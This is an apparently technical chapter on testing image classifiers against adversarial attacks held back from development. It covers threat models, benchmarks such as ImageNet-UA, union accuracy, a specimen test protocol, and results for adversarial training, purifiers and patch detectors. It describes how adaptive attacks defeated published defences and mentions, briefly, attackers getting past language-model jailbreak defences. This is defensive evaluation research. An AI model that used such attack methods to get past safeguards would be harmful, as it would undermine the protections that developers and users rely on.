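Nobody can test a model against attacks that don't exist yet, so testers treat some existing attacks as if they were unknown. The developers build the defence without those attacks, and the tester then runs them against the finished model. How well this imitates the future depends on several choices, which the tester should write down before the test begins:

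- what the defender knows before release
- what the attacker knows about the model and its defence
- which attacks the tester holds back, and how
- whether the defender may update the model, with what information and how quickly
- what score counts as success.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, if a developer claims only that a classifier "resists attacks", the developer can dismiss any failure as outside the claim's scope, and a critic can refute the claim by painting over the whole picture.

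### Five settings

*Position* describes the usual test as a game in which the defender prepares for one known attack type and the attacker then searches for an attack of that type. The defender wins if the error rate stays below one threshold on altered inputs and another on unaltered inputs. The thresholds depend on how much error the application can tolerate.

Varying who knows about which attack types, and when, gives five settings:

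| Setting | What the defender prepares for | What the attacker uses after release | Updates | Grade of newness tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attack | One type | The same type | None | Fresh search |
| Several known attacks | Several types | The same types | None | Fresh search, within each type |
| Unseen attack | Some types | At least one other type | None | Unseen attack type |
| New types disclosed over time | The types known so far | A growing set of types | After the defender learns how a new type works | Unseen type at first, then fresh search |
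| New attacks seen only as examples | The types known at release | A growing set of types | From altered inputs that the model has received | Unseen type at first, then fresh search |

Most published defences undergo only the single-attack test. A tester can use an adaptive attack in any of the five settings, but must find someone to design it.

An attack type can count as unseen even if it differs very little from a familiar one. For example, if the defender trained on changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, an attack that allows 9 steps is formally unseen. A tester therefore has to explain how the held-back attacks differ from the familiar ones.

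In practice, the defender's knowledge depends on who discovers an attack. *Position* gives three cases. If a research group publishes a new attack type, both sides learn of it at once. If an attacker discovers it privately, the defender faces an unseen attack until somebody notices. If the company's own security team discovers it, the defender knows about it before attackers do.

The two settings that allow updates are what *Position* calls continual adaptive robustness and adversarial resilience. Both tolerate a higher error rate against a new attack type until a grace period has passed, but they differ in what the defender receives. A defender who knows how the new type works can generate any number of examples from labelled training images, while one who has only the inputs that reached the product lacks the correct labels and the original images. Checking the update on the inputs that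 prompted it would only be a replay test, so the tester has to run the attack again on the updated model.

How to test updates is still unsettled. The obvious method is to introduce a fixed sequence of attacks and measure accuracy before and after each update. *Position* points out that a particular order may suit one defence better than another, and that this method ignores how long each update takes. If the grace period is a day, a defence that recovers to 50% accuracy in an hour is better than one that recovers to 60% in a week.

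### Ways of holding attacks back

The simplest way is to hold back individual examples. The tester generates adversarial examples with one procedure, gives the developer some and keeps the rest. This shows little more than whether the defence works on other images altered in the same way. Information about the held-back examples can also easily leak to the developer. If the attack produced five altered versions of each photograph and the tester splits them at random into two equal halves, then for any held-back version there is about a 94% chance (1 − (1/2)⁴) that the developer has at least one other version of the same photograph. Splitting by original photograph avoids this.

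Holding back an attack procedure is a harder test. The permitted changes stay the same, but the search algorithm is one that the developer did not use. This can expose a model that has only learned to resist one kind of search, as in the single-step training described earlier. The two algorithms have to be substantially different. Carlini and colleagues note that the basic iterative method is nearly identical to projected gradient descent except that it lacks the random starting point. Training on one and testing on the other is therefore barely a test against an unseen attack. An algorithm that uses only the model's final label would be a better choice.

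To test a defence against an unseen attack type, the tester has to keep a whole set of permitted changes out of training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark for this, ImageNet-UA, based on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Its six test attacks are warping the image, altering its JPEG-compressed form, adding fog, adding snow, adding patterned noise, and changing pixels within a limit on the sum of the changes. The researchers advise developers not to train on these six but encourage training on others.

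One of the six attacks limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which makes it similar to attacks that developers commonly train on. This sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length of the changes. If both limits were 1, the Euclidean type would therefore include every change in the supposedly unseen type, and a developer who had trained on it would already have prepared for them all. Under the benchmark's actual limits, neither type contains the other, but they are still more similar to each other than either is to the snow attack.

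In a rewritten version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) dropped that attack and built a larger collection of nineteen, none of which uses a standard limit on pixel changes. Eight are for testing, and defenders are not allowed to use them at all. The other eleven are available for tuning defences and for more complete evaluations.

Each attack has its own adjustable values, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the shape of a wood-grain pattern laid over the image. Projected gradient descent adjusts these values, within a limit, to make the model fail. This search is essential to the test because a model that copes with random snow may still fail when an attacker adjusts the snowflakes. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the attacks caused large drops in accuracy with the search, but without it had only a moderate effect,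 similar to ordinary image corruption.

The separate group for tuning matters because developers can learn about an attack without training on it. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a defence, each with a true accuracy of 30% under the held-back attack. On 1,000 test images, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 33%. In practice, the versions also differ in true accuracy, so a developer who picks the winner may be choosing one that happens to suit this attack. The reported score then overstates how well the defence would do against another unfamiliar attack, even though no adversarial example from the test entered the training data.

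A tester can also hold back one of the models used to make the examples. The developer trains the defence on examples made against the other models, and the tester then attacks it with examples made against the held-back one. This imitates an attacker who has no copy of the product. If the held-back model shares pre-trained weights with the others, its examples may closely resemble the ones the developer already has. If it is too different, its examples may not transfer, and the defence will look good only because the attack is weak.

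Tramèr and colleagues explain that two networks with the same architecture may still be a poor match, because training from different random starting points can make them differ greatly inside. They report that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defence that keeps 50% accuracy under such an attack could therefore have little or no robustness to a direct attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence, and attacking several such models at once.

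The last option is to hold back attacks by date. The tester freezes the defence and tests it only on attacks that appear afterwards. This comes closest to what happens after a real release, and it suits jailbreaks, which people keep inventing and posting online. But the developer may have known about an attack before it was published, and a newly published attack may be an old one under a new name. A later update to a pre-trained component can also bring in material from after the cut-off. Once the test attacks in a public benchmark are published, they are unseen only by developers who deliberately avoid them.

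### How strong the held-back attacks should be

The strength of the attacks that the tester holds back can determine the result. Kang and colleagues tested a model trained on Euclidean changes against the warping attack. The model seemed to resist small distortions well, but tests with larger ones showed that its robustness to Euclidean changes had not carried over to warping.

Their remedy is to test each attack at six strengths and compare the model with others trained directly on that attack. Write Acc(A, εₖ) for the model's accuracy under attack A at strength εₖ, and ATA(A, εₖ) for the best accuracy that direct adversarial training achieved at the same strength. The score is

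UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

A score of 100 means that the model's total accuracy over the six attack strengths equals that of direct training. For example, a model might keep 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% accuracy as the attack gets stronger, while direct training keeps 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 35%. The sums are 250 and 375, so the score is about 67. The score would be 91 if only the two weakest settings were used, and 25 if only the two strongest were used.

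Kang and colleagues also give rules for choosing the weakest and strongest distortions in the range. The weakest is the largest distortion that direct training handles almost as well as unaltered images, with accuracy within 3 percentage points of 87% on their dataset. The strongest is the smallest distortion that either pushes the accuracy of direct training below 25% or produces images that confuse people. When an image confuses people, its original label may no longer be right, so a mismatch with that label would not show that the model is wrong.

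Kaufmann and colleagues' rewritten benchmark is simpler. It uses three attack strengths, with results reported mainly for the middle one, and averages the accuracies without comparing them to direct training. They also ran a study to check that people could still recognise the images at the middle strength. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because the formulas and attacks differ.

### Combining the scores

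A tester who uses several attacks can report either the average robust accuracy across them or the union accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

Suppose a classifier gets all of 100 unaltered images right. Attack A fools it on 30 of them and attack B on 40. Its robust accuracy is 70% under A and 60% under B, so the average is 65%. The union accuracy depends on how many images both attacks fool:

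| Images that both attacks fool | Images that at least one attack fools | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 60% |
| 12, as expected if the failures are independent | 58 | 42% |
| 0 | 70 | 30% |

Union accuracy is at most the lowest robust accuracy in the set and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates. To find the exact figure, the tester has to record the result of every attack on every image. Carlini and colleagues recommend doing this, but add that the worst single attack often gives nearly the same figure.

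Union accuracy is the better measure of security because an attacker can try more than one attack. The average can hide a complete failure. One large model that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, a version of ConvNeXt-V2, averaged 19.2% over the eight test attacks but scored 0.0% under the JPEG attack, so its union accuracy was also 0.0%. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding a few weak ones raises it but can never raise union accuracy. The average is still useful for comparing models whose union accuracies are all close to zero.

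Even union accuracy can overstate a model's robustness, because an attacker may apply several changes to the same image. A model might recognise a stop sign in snow and a slightly warped stop sign, but not a slightly warped stop sign in snow. *Position* also includes accuracy under the worst sequence of attacks as a measure. A tester who uses this measure has to check again that people can still recognise the images, because the changes add up.

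### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

These scores mean little without the accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a defence can improve one while lowering the other. Suppose a defence raises robust accuracy from 10% to 40% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90%. If p is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, the defence adds 5(1 − p) errors per 100 inputs and removes 30p. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worth using only when p is more than 1/7. If an error on an adversarial example does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even point drops to 1/61. Carlini and colleagues say more generally that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and would do little harm.

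Some defences reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. For these, the tester also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the system rejects. A developer can make a detector catch more adversarial examples by lowering its threshold, so a detection rate on its own shows very little. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the results for every possible threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They also point out that some systems may reject adversarial examples but must still classify images that are merely noisy. The ordinary inputs in the test should therefore include blurred and badly lit pictures as well as clean ones.

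### Why held-back attacks are not enough

The designer of a held-back attack usually knew nothing about the defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers have developed and tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so these attacks may well do badly against a new defence, even a weak one.

Kaufmann and colleagues reduce this risk by giving their attacks full access to the finished model and requiring defenders to allow gradient calculations. But the benchmark runs the same eight attacks on every defence, so a defence that happens to disrupt the attacks' search could score well. A person studying that defence might see the problem and change the attack. Adaptive attacks of a single type don't test a defence against unseen types, so a thorough test needs both adaptive attacks and unseen types.

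Carlini and colleagues tell developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defense at this stage. Developers should attack the whole system, including any steps that clean up or reject inputs, and choose a loss function suited to that system. The search for a successful attack should run until doubling the number of steps no longer helps, because most real attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. It should also start from several random points, and they report that using at least 10 has worked well.

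Several of their checks are meant to catch a faulty attack. Allowing larger changes should never make the attack less successful, and with no limit it should always succeed. If the attacker may change every pixel by half the full brightness range, any image can become plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. A result that shows otherwise points to a mistake in the test. Another check tries at least 10,000 random changes to an image. If any of these causes an error that the more sophisticated search missed, that search needs improvement.

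For a defence that claims general robustness, they recommend also testing on rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise, without training on any of them. They also ask developers to release their code and trained models so that others can repeat the work. They don't regard the checklist as a certificate, because useless defences can probably pass every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not.

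### The re-examination of thirteen defences

Developers of image classifiers soon took up the advice about adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested against them in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Their study of thirteen defences, introduced in the first section, examined whether these tests were good enough.

They chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, and they reported on every defence they initially selected. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down reasons why it might fail, built an attack around the most promising reason, and revised the attack when it didn't work. They kept each attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent and added complications only when the simple version failed.

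One of the thirteen was k-Winners Take All, the network described earlier that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its developers had reported 13.1% accuracy for the basic version and 50.0% for a version with adversarial training, when each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations of the image to estimate the average slope of the loss around it, which smoothed out the network's sudden jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the basic version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained version, so the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

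Another defence, The Odds are Odd, added random noise to each input and rejected it if the model's class scores shifted suspiciously. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from a different class. The defence then detected 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. After they adjusted the attack to keep the scores matched under noise, the defence detected none of the examples and the model misclassified all of them.

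Holding back a procedure would not have been enough in this case. Projected gradient descent tends to produce examples that the model classifies wrongly with unusually high confidence. Another common procedure, which looks for the smallest successful change, produces examples that are unusually sensitive to noise. The detector's test could pick up both peculiarities. A developer could therefore have tuned it on one procedure, tested it on the other, and seen good results on both, even though an attacker who knows about the test can produce examples with neither peculiarity.

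A third defence used randomness in its calculations, and Tramèr and colleagues found that each attempt had a 5% to 10% chance of misclassifying even an unaltered test image. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one error. A test that submits each image only once would miss most of this weakness.

All but one of the groups behind the defences replied to Tramèr and colleagues, and those that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. The study shows that the original tests greatly overestimated these versions of the defences, though other versions of the same ideas might help. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and have to be fitted to each defence. If so, no fixed collection of held-back attacks can replace people who study the particular system.

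The same thing happened with language models in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attackers got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### A specimen protocol

The following protocol is for a classifier that screens photographs uploaded by strangers. The numbers are examples, and a tester should set them according to how much harm errors would do.

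1. **Write down the scenario.** Attackers have a copy of the model and know how the defence works. They may alter a photograph in any way that leaves its correct label clear to most people. The developer may update the model and has seven days to recover after learning of a new attack type. To pass, the model needs at least 92% accuracy on ordinary photographs, 50% union accuracy over known attack types and 30% over held-back types.

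2. **Sort the attack types into three groups.** Someone outside the development team gives the developer one group for training and one for tuning, and keeps the third sealed. Closely related types go in the same group.

3. **Look for hidden relatives.** The tester trains a trial model on the types in the developer's two groups and runs the sealed attacks against it. If it does almost as well against a sealed type as a model trained directly on that type, the sealed type is not new enough and needs replacing.

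4. **Set the strengths.** Using a reference model, the tester chooses at least three strengths for each attack, from one that barely affects a directly trained model to one that seriously damages it. A group of people labels a sample of the altered photographs, and the tester discards any strength at which they often disagree with the original label.

5. **Freeze the defence.** The developer hands over the weights, the code and every threshold. The tester records the date and a digital fingerprint of the files, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

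6. **Run the sealed attacks.** The tester makes new examples against the frozen model, using photographs that the developer has never had. Each attack uses at least 10 random starting points and runs until doubling the steps makes no difference. At least one further attack uses no gradients. If the model behaves randomly, the tester submits each example many times.

7. **Bring in adaptive attackers.** An independent team gets the same files and four weeks to break the defence. It may use any change that the scenario permits, and the tester records separately which successes fall within the developer's known types. If the team finds nothing, the report gives the time and computing power that it spent.

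8. **Test the updates.** The tester discloses the sealed types to the developer one at a time and repeats the exercise from the frozen model in several random orders. For each type, the tester measures accuracy before the update, the time the update takes, and accuracy afterwards on newly made examples of both that type and all earlier ones. If the scenario says that the developer will see only examples from use, the tester hands over altered photographs without labels or originals.

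9. **Report the results together.** The report gives accuracy for each attack and strength, the average, the union accuracy with and without the adaptive attacks, the accuracy on ordinary photographs and the false-alarm rate. It also gives the margin of error. With 1,000 photographs and a union accuracy of 30%, this is about 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level.

10. **Retire the sealed attacks.** Once the developer has seen the results, those attack types count as known, and the next version of the model needs a new sealed group.

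## How well does an unchanged model resist attack types it never saw?

Training a model against one kind of attack usually gives it some resistance to other kinds, but much less than training on those kinds would. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a search algorithm attacks a frozen model with attack types held back from training. These tests combine two of the four grades, an unseen attack type and a fresh search, but don't include an attack designed for the particular defence. Newer defences that clean or screen the input have higher reported scores, partly because some of them faced easier tests.

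### Training on small pixel changes

The original 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, which Kaufmann and colleagues later rewrote, shows how protection against ordinary pixel changes carries over to other attack types. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on photographs from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They trained each model against one of eight attack types: the benchmark's six held-back types and the two standard limits on pixel changes (per-pixel and Euclidean). The attacks ran for 200 steps in testing, compared with 10 or 30 in training.

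The held-back attacks work differently from attacks that change pixels directly. The JPEG attack converts the image to its compressed form, in which each number describes a pattern of coarse or fine detail in a small block. It runs projected gradient descent on those numbers and converts the result back to pixels. The warping attack gives every pixel an arrow pointing to where its new value comes from, then smooths the arrows so that neighbouring pixels move together. The fog attack adjusts the values that a standard graphics algorithm uses to draw fog.

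The strengths of these attacks have no common unit, so the researchers matched them by their effect. For patterned noise, for example, they tried ten strengths, each double the last, and measured how well directly trained models coped with each. They kept the six strengths at which accuracy fell off most like it did under the per-pixel attack. A model's overall score is the average of its UAR scores on the six held-back types, where 100 means that it does as well as direct training. Selected results were:

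| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on per-pixel changes | Average score on held-back types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, limit 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| Euclidean, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Euclidean, limit 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |
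| Both, limits 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Per-pixel training with a limit of only 4 brightness steps triples the score on held-back types, but raising the limit eventually lowers that score. A developer who tested only with per-pixel changes would pick the model with a limit of 16. That model is 9.4 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the model with a limit of 4, and it scores 4.8 points lower on the held-back types. Kang and colleagues suggest that training with large limits fits the model closely to per-pixel changes and makes it worse at everything else.

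Euclidean training transfers better. It raised the scores on all the held-back types except fog, even ones as different as warping and snow. The best Euclidean model reached about half the level of direct training but lost 9.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images. The model with a limit of 1,200 achieved most of the same benefit, scoring 46.8, and lost only 4.4 points.

Training on more than one attack type did little to help a model generalise. In joint training, the developer makes two altered versions of each image, one for each attack type, and trains on whichever gives the higher loss. Joint training on per-pixel and Euclidean changes took twice the computation of Euclidean training and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint training on per-pixel changes and warping did worse against warping than training on warping alone at a moderate strength. For each attack, the best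 model trained directly against it scored above 80, about 30 points higher than joint training achieved.

Some methods don't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but they also raise the score less. AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each training picture and uses no adversarial examples, raised one network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.2% to 95.1%. (These figures are higher than those in the table because the networks had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.) Pre-training a larger network on about a billion pictures raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither method helped against the JPEG attack, where scores stayed at about 1.8 or 1.9.

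These results are old, and the models are small by current standards. However, the large ConvNeXt-V2 model in the rewritten benchmark also failed completely under the JPEG attack, so greater size and a newer architecture are not enough to fix this weakness.

MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard from 2023, reports harsher results because it also measures each model's worst case. It tested 16 defended models on nine attack types, including limited pixel changes, spatial distortions and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but the best approach kept about 3.3% accuracy on its worst-case attack. Random guessing would give 10%, because the images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A model can do worse than guessing because the attacker steers it away from the right answer. The worst case depends heavily on the greatest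 strength tested, so 3.3% doesn't mean that these models fail under mild versions of every attack.

### Training on changes that people barely notice

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training in 2021 to cover many attack types at once. The developer trains the model on any altered image that looks similar enough to the original, rather than listing warps, colour shifts and pixel changes separately.

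The method measures similarity with a perceptual distance called LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. One passes both images through a neural network, records how strongly the units in several of its layers respond, scales those responses so that no layer dominates, and measures how far apart the two sets are. If φ(x) is the resulting list of numbers for image x, the distance is

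d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

A limit on perceptual distance can include small spatial distortions that a per-pixel limit excludes. For example, if an attacker shifts a picture of a black-and-white road sign sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the edges change from black to white. That is a change of 255 brightness steps, far outside a per-pixel limit of 8. But the network's responses hardly change, so the shifted picture stays close to the original in perceptual distance.

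Finding an adversarial example within the limit is harder than for pixel changes, because there is no simple formula for moving an image back inside. One solution is to add a penalty. The search looks for an image x′ that makes

ℓ(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

as large as possible. The first term rewards a wrong answer. The second is zero while the image stays within the limit ε, and grows once it leaves. The search starts from a tiny random change and follows the gradient, with a larger λ in later steps to pull the image back. The developer then trains the classifier on the result, as in ordinary adversarial training. Each search step takes extra computation, since it has to go through the similarity network as well as the classifier.

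According to Dai and colleagues, models trained this way resisted per-pixel, Euclidean, recolouring and spatial attacks, although training had not explicitly used any of them. But as noted earlier, the perceptual set used in training already contains many of the changes those four attacks can make, so the result falls somewhere between resisting a new search within that set and resisting an unseen attack type.

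Broader training sets also tend to lower accuracy on unaltered images, as they did in ImageNet-UA whenever the limits grew.

Variation regularisation, Dai and colleagues' own method, can be added to ordinary or perceptual adversarial training. Its purpose is to stop the model's internal features from moving much when an attacker alters the image, for the theoretical reasons given earlier. For each training image x with label y, the developer minimises

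max ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖,

where x′, x₁ and x₂ can be any permitted variants of x and h(x) is the list of features. The second maximum is the variation defined earlier, here for a single image, so training needs two searches per image.

The weight λ sets how much the second search counts in training. Suppose one model has a worst-case loss of 0.60 and its features can move by 2.0, while another has a loss of 0.70 and its features can move by only 0.5. With λ = 0, the first has the lower training objective. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.80 and 0.75, so the second has the lower objective. The second model is slightly worse against the known attack but may be better against others. If λ is too large, training pushes the model towards features that barely respond to anything, and accuracy on ordinary images falls.

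Dai and colleagues report that the penalty improved robustness to unseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in 100 categories) and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Combining it with perceptual training gave the highest union accuracy then known over per-pixel, Euclidean, spatial and recolouring attacks. The resulting model still misclassified most images under the perceptual attack itself.

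### Cleaning the input first

Purification leaves the classifier as it is and uses a second model to remove the attacker's changes from the input before classification. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic images. Removing the noise is meant to remove the attacker's small changes too. The diffusion model never trains on adversarial examples, so every attack type is new to it.

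*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the relations between different parts of a picture. It starts with a model that has learned to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. To fill in a hole in a roll of tape, for instance, the model relies mainly on the surrounding patches and on another similar hole. The researchers found that an adversarial change too slight to notice made the model rely on distant, irrelevant patches, and the reconstruction got much worse.

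A large reconstruction error therefore indicates that something may be wrong with the input. The defence uses projected gradient descent, which attackers also use, but moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the error. After a set number of steps, it passes the adjusted input to the classifier.

Dou and colleagues then improved the purifier by training it on adversarial examples that fooled the purifier and classifier together under a per-pixel limit of 8/255. They adjusted the purifier until the classifier labeled the cleaned images correctly. They then tested it under two limits they had not used in this training. One limited the sum of the absolute changes to all brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 12. The other limited the Euclidean length of the change to 1. The third dataset, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers.

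| Purifier | CIFAR-10, total / Euclidean | CIFAR-100, total / Euclidean | SVHN, total / Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 44.3% / 60.8% | 13.5% / 27.5% | 46.1% / 63.3% |
| AMRM-Pure with a plain autoencoder | 44.4% / 60.7% | 13.0% / 29.6% | 47.1% / 60.5% |
| AMRM-Pure with a diffusion model | 65.1% / 73.6% | 41.2% / 43.3% | 55.5% / 70.2% |

The plain version did about as well as DiffPure, and the diffusion version did considerably better. The better generative model doesn't explain all of the gain. When Dou and colleagues used the same kind of fine-tuned diffusion model to add and then remove noise, as DiffPure does, accuracy under the per-pixel attack was 47.6%, compared with 62.1% for their own cleaning procedure.

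But the unseen attacks seem to have been easier than the one used in training. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion version kept 62.1% accuracy under the per-pixel attack used in training, and 65.1% and 73.6% under the two unseen attacks. The difference in size limits helps explain this. The 8/255 per-pixel limit allows a Euclidean length of 1.74, as worked out earlier, and a total change of about 96, so the purifier had trained on larger changes than the unseen attacks' limits of 1 and 12 allowed. The unseen attacks could change a few pixels by a large amount, which the training attack could not. But all three limits concern pixel values, so the result doesn't indicate how the purifier would handle warping or snow.

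The Euclidean figure is also somewhat uncertain. Dou and colleagues report 69.6%, 73.6% and 75.5% in different experiments with the same defence, classifier and limit. They tested 512 images at a time, so sampling error alone is about 4 percentage points either way.

Purifiers are easy to overrate because attackers often have trouble computing gradients through them. Dou and colleagues' main attack took this into account. It ran for 200 steps, calculated gradients through the whole system, and averaged each gradient over 20 runs to allow for the purifier's randomness. Their results under the per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10 show how much the procedure matters:

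| Attack procedure | Accuracy of the diffusion version |
|---|---|
| Three black-box attacks | 93.0% to 93.4% |
| Approximate gradients, averaged over 20 runs | 85.4% |
| AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, with full gradients | 75.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with full gradients, averaged over 20 runs | 62.1% |

The defence would look almost perfect if it were tested only with the black-box attacks. The results on unseen attack types are more credible than most results of this sort because they come from the strongest kind of procedure in the table.

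Dou and colleagues also designed an attack for this particular defence. It searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong but the purifier can still reconstruct well, so that the purifier will change it little. A weight α balances these two aims, and at α = 1 only the classification error counts. At α = 0.9, the defence still had 88.3% accuracy, which they attribute to a conflict between the two aims. But the custom search may have been poor, because its goal at α = 0.9 is almost the same as that of an ordinary attack, which reduced accuracy to 62.1%. The defence has passed a defence-aware search with standard methods, but its resistance to a well-made adaptive attack is uncertain.

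Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 93.1%, compared with 96.8% for an undefended classifier. The defence is also slow. A batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images took about 30 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, nearly a second per image, and larger ImageNet pictures took about two seconds each. That delay might be acceptable for a photo-upload service but is too long for a car's lane detector.

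A claim about "unknown" attacks can be much weaker, as another purifier shows. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the attacker's change and subtract it from the image. They make the training examples with several classifiers, and after each batch they tend to switch to one whose outputs differ strongly from the last one's. They report average defence rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and above 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

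Liu and colleagues use "unknown attacks" to mean examples made against a classifier other than the protected one. The attacker in this test has no access to the protected system and relies on transfer. The test reasonably models an attack on a private online service, but not one on a released product, where the attacker can run a new search against the denoiser and classifier together. The results for AMRM-Pure suggest that such a search could lower the figures a great deal.

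### Detecting patches and other altered images

A detector also leaves the classifier unchanged, but it blocks suspicious inputs instead of repairing them. It sometimes blocks ordinary users' legitimate inputs too, and these false alarms don't show up in the classifier's own accuracy.

Patches are a natural test for detectors because anyone can print one and stick it on an object. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten patch designs from an earlier collection onto photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two large image datasets. They used a pre-trained network to turn each picture into a list of features, then trained a simple classifier to tell clean pictures from those with one of the patch designs. They tested it on new photographs with either the same design or the other nine.

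On familiar patch designs, the best detector was right about 99% of the time on both COCO and ImageNet. It combined VGG16, an older convolutional network, with AdaBoost, a method that adds up many very simple rules. On unfamiliar designs, AdaBoost was among the methods whose accuracy fell most. The best detector there combined a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, with a linear classifier. It was about 97% accurate on familiar designs, but on unfamiliar ones its accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. A developer who chose a detector by its score on familiar designs would therefore have missed the one that did best on unfamiliar designs. The developer who chose a model by its score on per-pixel changes made a similar mistake.

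The design used in training made a large difference too. A linear classifier using VGG16's features was right 80% of the time on COCO after training on one design and 59% after training on another. Half the pictures were clean and half were patched, so guessing would give 50%. Common ways of varying the training images, such as cutting out random squares or distorting colours, barely changed the transformer-based detector's results. Adding random noise to the test pictures lowered its average accuracy on unfamiliar designs to about 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet.

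This test is easier than a new search for patches that evade the detector, although the paper's title mentions unseen adversaries. The ten designs predate the detector and all belong to one attack type. Their makers optimised them to fool three older image classifiers, not to avoid detection. An attacker with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a patch until the detector missed it, so accuracy in use might well be lower than 77%.

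Even 80% accuracy could be impractical for many products. Suppose one picture in a thousand has an adversarial patch, and the detector misses 20% of patched pictures and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 pictures, it would catch 80 of the 100 patched ones and raise 19,980 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 250 would be real.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector, which looks for traces that many attack types share. It compares two descriptions of the same image. One is a list of features from a neural network, which an attack has to change to fool the classifier, and the other is a coarser version of the image itself. To make the coarser version, the detector multiplies each brightness value by a power of ten, drops the decimals, and replaces the result with the prime number just below or just above it, depending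 on a secret bit for each pixel. For example, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the detector stores it as 0.37 or 0.41.

An adversarial example tends to move close to another category in the first description but stay closer to its original neighbours in the second. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances within one group of points with the pattern within another. It makes these comparisons for the nearest neighbours and for a fixed set of typical points, producing six numbers that a standard classifier uses to predict whether the image is clean.

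On CIFAR-10, overall detection accuracy was above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks, which included pixel changes, patches, rotations and spatial distortions. It fell to 85.7% for Gaussian blur because blurring affects both descriptions in similar ways. The final classifier learns from labelled examples, so a score is evidence about an unseen attack type only if the developers left that attack out of training. Attacks aimed only at the image classifier also aren't designed to evade the detector.

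Kaul and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that made the two descriptions agree as closely as possible. The attacker knew the detector's design but not the secret bits. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images. If each attempt independently has an 84% chance of being caught, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

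For the proof mentioned in the title, Kaul and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the mismatch for altered images differs from the mismatch for clean ones by at least a margin τ. If τ is greater than zero and the detector estimates the mismatch accurately enough, a threshold halfway between the two ranges will separate altered images from clean ones. But the formula allows τ to be zero, in which case the theorem guarantees no separation. The researchers also say that the results describe small neighbourhoods of images, not the whole space.

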